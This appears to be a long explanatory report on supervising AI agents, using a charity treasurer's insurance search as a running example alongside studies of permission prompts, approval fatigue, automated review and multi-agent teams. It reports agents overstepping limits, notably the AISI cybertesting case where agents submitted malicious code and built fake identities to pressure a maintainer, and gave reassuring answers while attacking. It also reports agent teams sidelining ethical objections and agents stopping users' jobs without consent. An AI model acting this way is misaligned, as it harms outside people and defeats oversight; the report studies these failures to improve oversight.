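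Some experienced users don't watch continuously. Vorwerck quotes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. The engineer also left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. This approach relies on inspection after the work is done, which can work well if a person reviews the changes before anyone uses them.

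The data show that experienced users keep intervening after they stop approving each action. But this is only weak evidence that they actively monitor the agents, and it doesn't show whether they step in at the right time. A better test would be to plant errors in agents' runs and measure how many users stop the errors before they cause damage.

### An agent that went beyond its task

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documented a serious case in its *Incident Report*. Its staff were testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and took actions on the real internet that targeted real people or organisations.

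*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

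We can infer very little about ordinary use from the rate of nine in 43, because the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that the developers normally use. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going outside the intended limits. But agents behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

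The case shows what can happen when a goal is much clearer than its limits. The agent had no instructions either way about deceiving people, and it had access to people outside the test. The behaviour started on 25 July, but the test had no live monitoring designed to detect problems. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

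Asking the agent about its plans might not have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the test, done for AISI. The model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. Users therefore can't rely on an agent's reassuring answers instead of restricting its actions.

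### The treasurer's agent

The treasurer gives the agent the fuller instructions and no payment details. The table below shows which steps need a person:

| Step | Who is needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and limits | Treasurer | The agent doesn't know about the deliveries |
| Plan the search | Treasurer reads the plan | A bad order could leave the charity uninsured |
| Search public websites | Agent alone | Mistakes are easy to correct |
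| Fill in quote forms | Agent, with questions to the treasurer | Wrong answers could invalidate the cover |
| Compare the quotes | Agent, then treasurer checks the finalists | An exclusion may appear only in the full wording |
| Choose and pay | Treasurer | The charity is committing money |
| Cancel the old policy | Treasurer | The charity needs continuous cover |
| Inspect the result | Treasurer | The agent's report isn't independent evidence |

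The agent first plans to cancel the old policy before buying a new one. The treasurer reverses the order and lets the agent start. Twenty minutes later, the agent stops at a quote form that requires the number of volunteers who drive. The charity's records don't include this, so the treasurer checks the rota and answers six.

The agent then recommends a policy for £495. The treasurer opens the full wording and finds that the policy excludes deliveries. The agent had relied on the insurer's summary page, so the treasurer tells it to recheck every quote, including those it rejected, against the full wording of each policy. On the second check, the agent finds a policy for £545 that meets every requirement.

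The treasurer approves it and adds a virtual card with a £545 limit. The agent submits the payment, but the insurer's website times out. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through without the confirmation reaching the agent.

Agents often handle delayed or repeated requests badly. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a set of tests called Limbo, in which a request can time out and still take effect later. Wang and colleagues report that when a request was still in progress or arrived twice, leading models duplicated the action 56–74% of the time. An idempotency key is a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. When the developers attached one to every such action, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

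The treasurer can't add that feature to the insurer's website. The card limit should block a second full payment, but stopping to check is still safest. The treasurer tells the agent not to try again, logs in to the account with the insurer and finds one payment and a policy that starts on Monday. On Monday, the treasurer confirms that the new cover has begun and then cancels the old policy.

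## How well people approve plans and actions

During the insurance search, the agent needed the treasurer's approval for only a few kinds of action, such as paying. Some agents ask before almost every action that could change something. Showing a person each step before it happens improves safety only if they read later requests as carefully as the first.

### What a permission prompt demands

A permission prompt appears when the model's output contains a tool call that the application's rules don't allow automatically. The application holds the call and shows the user the command or form, often with a line of explanation. The user can allow the call, refuse it or, in many products, tell the application to stop showing prompts for actions of that kind.

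Deciding properly whether to approve an action can take much longer than clicking the button. If the agent asks to submit a proposal form to an insurer, the treasurer needs to know what the form contains, whether submitting it commits the charity to anything, and whether the charity could withdraw it. The approval prompt may include none of this information. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, and remember both the plan and what the agent has already done. Current interfaces give little help with this.

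A request for approval can also look right when the action is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". (A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code.) The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An approval prompt for that command would show that the agent wanted to delete branches, as the user had asked, so the user would have to notice where the branches were to refuse it.

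After dozens of harmless requests, people tend to stop looking for such details. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

### Actions and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To judge the reviewers, we would need to know how many requests deserved a refusal, and the usage data don't include that. An earlier Anthropic article gave the approval rate as 93%, and the rise could mean that users have become less attentive or that the agent now proposes fewer bad actions.

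People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is almost as permissive in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. These settings, and the growth of automatic approval as users gain experience, suggest that many people respond to frequent prompts by getting rid of them.

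People push back more on plans, probably because a plan is usually in ordinary language and concerns a goal they understand, whereas an action prompt may show a line of code. There is also only one plan to review for perhaps dozens of actions. But rejecting a plan is often just a way to ask for a change. A treasurer might reject a safe plan because they would like the agent to try local brokers first, so the 39% shows that people engage with plans but doesn't show whether they catch the dangerous ones.

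Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what the user expects, because it can revise the plan later or carry it out badly. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers nonetheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. "Buy the new policy, then cancel the old one" is the right order, but the agent could still enter next year's date on the form. The treasurer can check the order by reading the plan, but has to look at the form to catch the wrong date.

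### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring how well people review actions requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

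The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 that people approved, while people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow from these:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
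| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or auto mode could stop a command, together they would block 943 commands and miss 110. Adding the person to auto mode would raise the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Here people blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of the ones it allowed. If people and auto mode had made unrelated mistakes, about 100 commands would have got past both. The actual figure was 110, which suggests that they tended to miss some of the same kinds of commands. The difference isn't large, and it depends on only six commands. People might do better if they saw just the doubtful cases instead of every routine request.

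The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it might also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the test at random.

Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Perhaps they had learned to click through prompts in their ordinary work, or couldn't tell what the commands did. In either case, users would probably still approve many dangerous commands if a product showed fewer prompts without changing them.

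The 13.6% rate may not hold for people in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if customers let agents work for longer. (It says auto mode users in organisations ship about 25% more code changes.) The testers weren't protecting their own files, and a programmer whose company's database is at risk might read more carefully. The experiment also covered only one kind of danger, an obviously harmful command, so it doesn't show how well a treasurer or auto mode would spot a policy with the wrong exclusion.

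The experiment measured only missed dangers, but false alarms matter too, because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100% and been useless. The gap between 143 and 937 is still too large for these doubts to explain entirely, at least for flagrant commands.

### How automated review works

In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Some actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. The reviewing model checks riskier ones against a list of dangers and against what the user has authorised. It first gives a quick yes or no that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. A separate check looks for malicious instructions in material that the agent reads.

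The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that a bad action is fine. A person reading an approval prompt isn't protected this way, and often has little besides the agent's explanation to go on.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked it because the role went far beyond the request.

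In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous and it caught 83% of those, it would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Most of its blocks would be false alarms, but that is tolerable if the agent just has to try again and the user doesn't have to do anything.

The 83% comes from a much harder test than the experiment with the paid testers. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. The set is very small, and Anthropic updated the reviewer before making it the default, so its current rate could differ. Anthropic's engineers call auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone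 who already reviews each action carefully.

Anthropic also looked at ordinary use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was rated as damage to a live system or worse, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so this supports the experiment less strongly than a randomised trial would.

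Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps on those plans. The tests of auto mode concern code, so there is less evidence about how well it works for people who use an agent to handle email or fill in forms.

### Outside tests and a case for limiting access

Anthropic also paid outside companies to test auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found that auto mode initially missed 12% of a set of deliberately difficult synthetic attacks, and 7% after improvements.

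Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models using auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the test provides almost no evidence about how well auto mode's reviewer works.

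The comparison with OpenAI is more informative about automated review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automated reviewer, a reduction of more than two-thirds. However, OpenAI updated the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Some risk remains even though no attack succeeded in the test. Repeating a scenario ten times gives less information than trying ten different ones. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible with a success rate of about 4%. Real attackers will also look for scenarios that work. In addition, the test's designers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model.

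In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. Willison is less convinced that it protects against prompt injection, and wants more independent confirmation. Willison also notes that a reviewer that blocks 89% of harmful actions lets 11% through, and would rather find practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

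This seems right when the user can do without the access, as with the charity's card details. But an agent that can't reach the insurer's website can't get a quote, so some access has to remain, and something still has to check how the agent uses it.

### When people approve the agent's judgment

Refusing is the right response to a dangerous command, but many decisions in a plan have no single right answer. The treasurer might reasonably prefer a low premium or a low excess, and an agent that has read all the quotes may make a good argument for either.

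*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested how far experts make such decisions themselves. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical estimation of cause and effect, worked with Claude Code for about an hour to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative ran a voluntary advisory service for farms, and the practitioners had to recommend whether to expand or end it.

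Each analysis involved four choices between two defensible options. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes them, the analyst had to decide:

- whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost
- which of two statistical methods to use to compare the farms
- whether to assess the whole membership or only the farms that had enrolled
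- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more

The recommendation was a fifth choice. For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

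On the four analytical choices, participants picked the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so participants following only their own preferences would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. They chose the first option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points.

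Participants who took a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed.

The agent's preference had a weaker effect on the final recommendation, moving it by 17 points (p = 0.069). If the preference had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. But each person made four analytical choices and only one recommendation, so the estimate for the recommendation is much less precise, and a moderately large effect remains possible.

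The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly. Someone who measures productivity differently may get a different estimate of the service's benefit and base their recommendation on it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly chosen preferences alone predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A treasurer could therefore choose the final policy quite freely but still base that choice on a table whose columns the agent had chosen.

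When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A person who finds an argument convincing may sensibly give it as the reason, so participants weren't necessarily hiding anything. But a supervisor who read only their explanations would have had little chance of seeing how much the agent contributed.

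Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't foolish, and the agent seems to have improved the work in other ways. Serious flaws appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65.

In a November 2026 essay, *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?*, management scholar Nicolai Foss notes that the study covered one task with no real consequences, and that the hidden instructions made the agent's preferences stronger than usual (summarised in Heil 2026, *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*). KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. So 86% is probably a poor guide to how often experts defer to an ordinary agent.

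Foss focuses more on how the influence works. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A manager may approve an investment that an analyst has in effect chosen by deciding which figures to present. An agent can control a user's decision in the same way.

This matters more when many people use the same agent. In simulations for the study, an agent without hidden instructions chose the same combination of methods in 91% of 123 runs. Four choices with two options each allow 16 combinations, so random selection would have produced any given one about 6% of the time. If three trustees each consult this agent and all approve the decision, their approvals may rest on a single evaluation.

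### Does expertise help?

Research experience, education and self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the AI agent's influence in the Anthropic study. That fits older research on anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or suggestion to pull later judgments towards it. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The asking prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as undergraduates. The students mostly admitted this, while the estate agents attributed their valuations to the property and their professional judgment.

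*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports that expertise affected how 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science hiring test. Participants who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, though they completed less of the test.

The two results are compatible because an expert can recognise the error in an invalid calculation, but there is no error to notice in a choice between two defensible methods. In that case, knowing more statistics may just make the agent's argument easier to appreciate. An hour spent learning about exclusions should therefore help the treasurer catch mistakes, but it may not help them resist a good argument for a higher excess.

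Hidden influence can also move people towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sabour and colleagues with 233 participants, some of whom had advisers with secret instructions to promote a worse choice. In financial decisions, participants' preferences shifted towards that choice by up to 38 percentage points. Even so, 86.8% of the people with one misleading adviser and 78.9% of those with the other called it helpful in those decisions.

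### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". An automatic system takes over the routine work and leaves its operators responsible for the unusual cases. Those cases need the most skill, but the operators have lost the practice and the awareness of the system that routine work gave them.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. Their argument has five main steps:

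1. Agents make costly mistakes that nobody can fully predict in testing or reliably catch by reading the final output. Someone therefore has to supervise them while they work.
2. Supervision requires attention, knowledge of the task, critical thinking and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing.
3. Current products make this difficult. They produce more information than people can read, show recommendations before people have formed a view, and ask for approval again and again.
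4. Prolonged use weakens the abilities that supervision requires, because people practise the work less and lose track of what is happening.
5. Developers may then train systems on people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent, training can reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes supervision worse again.

They conclude that current ways of building and using agents damage oversight, and that developers should take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

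The first three steps are well supported. The experiment with paid testers is strong evidence for the third, even if the exact rate is uncertain. The evidence for the fourth is more mixed. The experiment with programmers learning Trio didn't test whether they lost existing skills. One of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which is a very different task from supervising an agent, and they call this evidence initial. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session doesn't show skill loss either, since a break might reverse it. The fifth step is a plausible warning, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a potential feedback loop.

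Much of their conclusion would hold without the last two steps. If products already make good supervision unrealistic, developers have reason to change them even if nobody's skills decline. The last two steps matter because they imply that waiting will make the problem worse.

Automated review may leave people out of practice for the unusual sessions in which they still have to decide. Auto mode handles routine approvals and returns to manual prompts when it has blocked the agent repeatedly. By then, the user may not have read an approval prompt for weeks.

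### The proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues divide their remedies into six groups. Some make users think before approving, for example by having them record their own decision first or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Others reduce the number of decisions by limiting what the agent may do alone or by grouping related changes into one review.

A third group measures the overseer. An organisation can track whether people spend less time on each review, or plant known errors and see who catches them. The swapped prompt in Anthropic's experiment was a planted error. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. People may also learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

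The other groups concern the organisation. People need training and regular practice without AI. They also need breaks and someone to take over during long tasks. The person who approves should have the necessary expertise, no output target, and nothing to gain from approving quickly. In a charity, another trustee could approve cancelling the old policy.

Few of these remedies have good evidence with agents, and one did badly in a related trial. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports a randomised study of 48 doctors who classified heart sounds with help from an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's accuracy in stages from 90% to zero, and the doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Requiring some doctors to form their own view before seeing the system's answer didn't improve their results. In the final stage, they were right 52% of the time, compared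 with 65% for those who saw the answer first.

The study used a laboratory task, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so completely. Even so, writing down a view first may not protect someone who is unsure of it, though the note is still useful as a record.

### Three replies to the argument

Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to approve, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Claude Code users' settings suggest that people do adapt, but partly by switching off the approval prompts, which is a sensible response to an annoying product but not the kind of adaptation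 the optimists expected.

Clearer explanations and more detailed logs probably won't solve the whole problem, though some people think they will. Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are tools like these. But people rarely read every detail, explanations can be wrong or increase unjustified trust, and a better interface doesn't make an employee less tired. The Anthropic study supports these doubts, since its agent explained itself well and people still followed it.

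The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future advances, while safety rules require oversight now. They also argue that users can want conflicting things, so no agent will suit everyone perfectly, and that training on users' preferences could reward the fluent, agreeable answers that weaken oversight.

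Automated review is less ambitious than the third view because it only needs a reviewer that does better than a person clicking through prompts, not a perfect agent. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, but only for properties that don't require judgment. Auto mode goes further by judging whether a user authorised an action. Anthropic's results suggest that, on obviously dangerous commands, software can make this judgment better than most people do in practice.

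They also note that early evidence suggests people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that adds useful friction could lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Main benefit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Saves attention for serious actions | People may still approve a dangerous one |
| Plan review | The user can spot a wrong aim or a bad order | The agent may carry out the plan badly |
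| Competing options | The user can see that there is a choice | The agent still selects and describes the options |
| Automated checks | They work equally well after 50 actions | They miss some dangers and can't know unstated wishes |
| Restricted access | It works even if nobody is paying attention | The agent can misuse the access it still has |

Restricting access should come first, since it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment during the run. Anthropic notes that running an agent in a sealed-off environment takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability. For a small charity, though, restricting access may just mean leaving the email account disconnected and using a payment card with a spending limit.

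The evidence is strongest for using automated checks to catch flagrant mistakes in the remaining actions. But these checks can't replace the treasurer's knowledge. A check based only on the treasurer's messages and the agent's actions can't account for volunteers delivering meals unless a message mentions it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

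A small number of prompts can then cover payments, cancellations and anything else that would be hard to undo. Since the testers did badly even early in their sessions, these prompts also need to be better. "Allow the agent to submit this form?" gives the treasurer almost nothing to check. "Cancel the current policy from Monday? The new policy also starts on Monday" gives the dates that matter, which the treasurer can confirm in the insurer's account.

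The treasurer should review the plan's purpose and order, then ask about the choices in it. The Anthropic study suggests that agents present the strongest case for each side, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Turner, a data scientist, suggests standing instructions that make the agent list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Neither idea has been properly tested with agents, and an agent can easily write a weak case for the option it doesn't favour.

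The treasurer could ask, "Which decisions did you make in choosing the £545 policy, and what would we have bought if you had decided differently?" If the answer is that a policy at £560 has half the excess, the trustees can discuss whether that is worth another £15.

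## Teams of agents and agents that keep running

A permission prompt protects people only if someone is there to read it. The user may see neither the prompts nor the plan when several agents divide a task and return a single result. The same can happen when an agent starts work without a request, on a schedule or in response to an event such as an email arriving.

### Several agents behind one window

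Suppose the treasurer gives next year's insurance search to a team of agents. The treasurer types one request, and a managing agent splits it among three others. One collects quotes, another compares them and a third writes the recommendation. Each gets its instructions from the managing agent and has its own context, which won't include the meal deliveries unless the managing agent's brief or a shared file mentions them.

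If the first agent's brief specifies only "£5 million of public liability cover for a lunch club", every quote may be for the wrong activity. The second agent can still rank those quotes correctly, and the third can describe the cheapest one accurately. The treasurer receives one tidy page without seeing the handover where the mistake happened and, as with some AutoGen applications, may not know that a team of agents produced it.

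The extra agents might catch such mistakes, as colleagues sometimes do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, a study led by Anthropic. They gave twelve tasks to single agents and to teams built on the same model.

Ten of the tasks asked a consultancy for a business proposal. The researchers based each one on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted a larger market share and higher profits, goals that the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two were software tasks: a news recommender, where false articles drew the most views, and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

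The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director and cost analyst, and emailed one another. For a fairer comparison, the single agent received the same list of roles, along with instructions to simulate a discussion among them. A model then scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, using the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores, but it was still 2.27 points without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also gave the teams lower scores (0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1).

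The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, usually did their part without considering ethics. Other agents ignored the emails that raised concerns, then left the objectors off later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a fairly balanced ranking method, then approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation. A user who saw only the finished product would not have known about the objections or the approval.

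With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap nearly disappeared on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was unchanged on the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, so a team doesn't always behave worse than one agent.

### When no agent owns the result

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models to look for the cause. The basic team had a manager and eight coding agents that couldn't message one another. In the sepsis task, treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The instructions specified a system that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000.

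No system could do both. The test set had 28 sepsis patients among 100, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The task therefore measured which goal the agents gave up. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than single agents did, which meant missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or even testing a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will do on another task.

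Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The term comes from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the code and tested the whole system less often, so they found fewer harmful results. They were also less likely to try to fix the ones they found.

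Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's final result, which may have biased it towards finding neglect in bad runs, although it had to quote evidence. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained the gap only for Opus 4.7.

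Some of the most natural remedies didn't reliably close the gap. These included having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models.

Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better but unevenly. The most reliable remedy was to name a lead and also have the manager write a document setting out the whole system's safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought all five models back to roughly the single-agent level on the sepsis task, but only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

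The treasurer could apply this idea by asking the manager to give every agent the full list of conditions and to assign one agent to reject any recommendation that breaks a condition. None of these studies tested it on insurance, and the treasurer would still have to read the policy.

### A separate agent for each person

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user but drew on the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where team members could message one another.

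| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of work completed, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for releasing code | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, patient's details given in one call | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 83.3% | 71.1% |
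| Clinic calendar, details spread over several calls | Same | 84.6% | 70.2% |

The fourth setting involved group food orders and travel bookings in which one user made a specific request, such as to order only a side dish. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

In the teams, the request was usually sent but often arrived too late. It was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed runs, but was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47–67%. A user whose agent truthfully reported "I've told the others" might well still have received the wrong meal.

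In the budget setting, as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Adding a team lead helped in the budget setting, where nobody was setting priorities, but made almost no difference to the food orders and bookings. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5% succeeded without any change, 47.4% with a lead in charge of checkout, and 73.1% with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. A lead can't act on an unread message, so the right remedy depends on how the team is failing.

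### From simulations to real products

These experiments are good evidence that the arrangement itself can change the outcome, because the researchers kept the model and task the same and repeated the runs many times. They don't measure how often this happens in deployed products. The researchers built a conflict between two goals or between users into each task, and many ordinary jobs have no such conflict. A real team might also have better tools, or a person who questions the work partway through.

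The studies aren't fully independent either. Anthropic employed most of the first study's team and supported the other two teams through its fellows programme, and the second study reused the first one's software tasks. The third study also tested OpenAI and Alibaba models and found similar problems, so the problems are less likely to be specific to Claude.

Paliskara and colleagues point out that groups of agents have already caused harm outside simulations, including by hijacking a public wiki. This proves such harm is possible, but no single agent was doing the same job for comparison.

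### Agents that start by themselves

An always-on agent runs the same loop as any other agent, but a clock or an event starts the loop. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced agents that an organisation's staff can share and that keep working in the cloud while they are away (OpenAI, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can schedule these agents or have them respond to requests in the messaging app Slack (Neowin, *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*).

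Suppose the treasurer sets up an agent in March to read the charity's inbox every morning and deal with anything about insurance, and gives it no other instructions. Each run starts with those instructions, any notes saved from earlier runs, and whatever has arrived in the inbox, so people who email the charity also influence what the agent does.

In May, a volunteer writes, "No deliveries this week." The agent saves a note that deliveries have stopped. In June, the insurer sends a questionnaire, and the agent answers that the club doesn't deliver meals. The treasurer sees the notification "Insurer's questionnaire completed", which is accurate but doesn't show what the agent answered.

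An early mistake can spoil the later steps of a single run, but here it also spoils later runs, and the treasurer can't find the cause by looking only at June. Correcting the questionnaire isn't enough, because the note will still be there in July. The treasurer has to delete the note and check everything the agent has done since May that relied on it.

### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September 2026, describing them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each Dot works on a separate cloud computer with a web browser, and plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their intended jobs.

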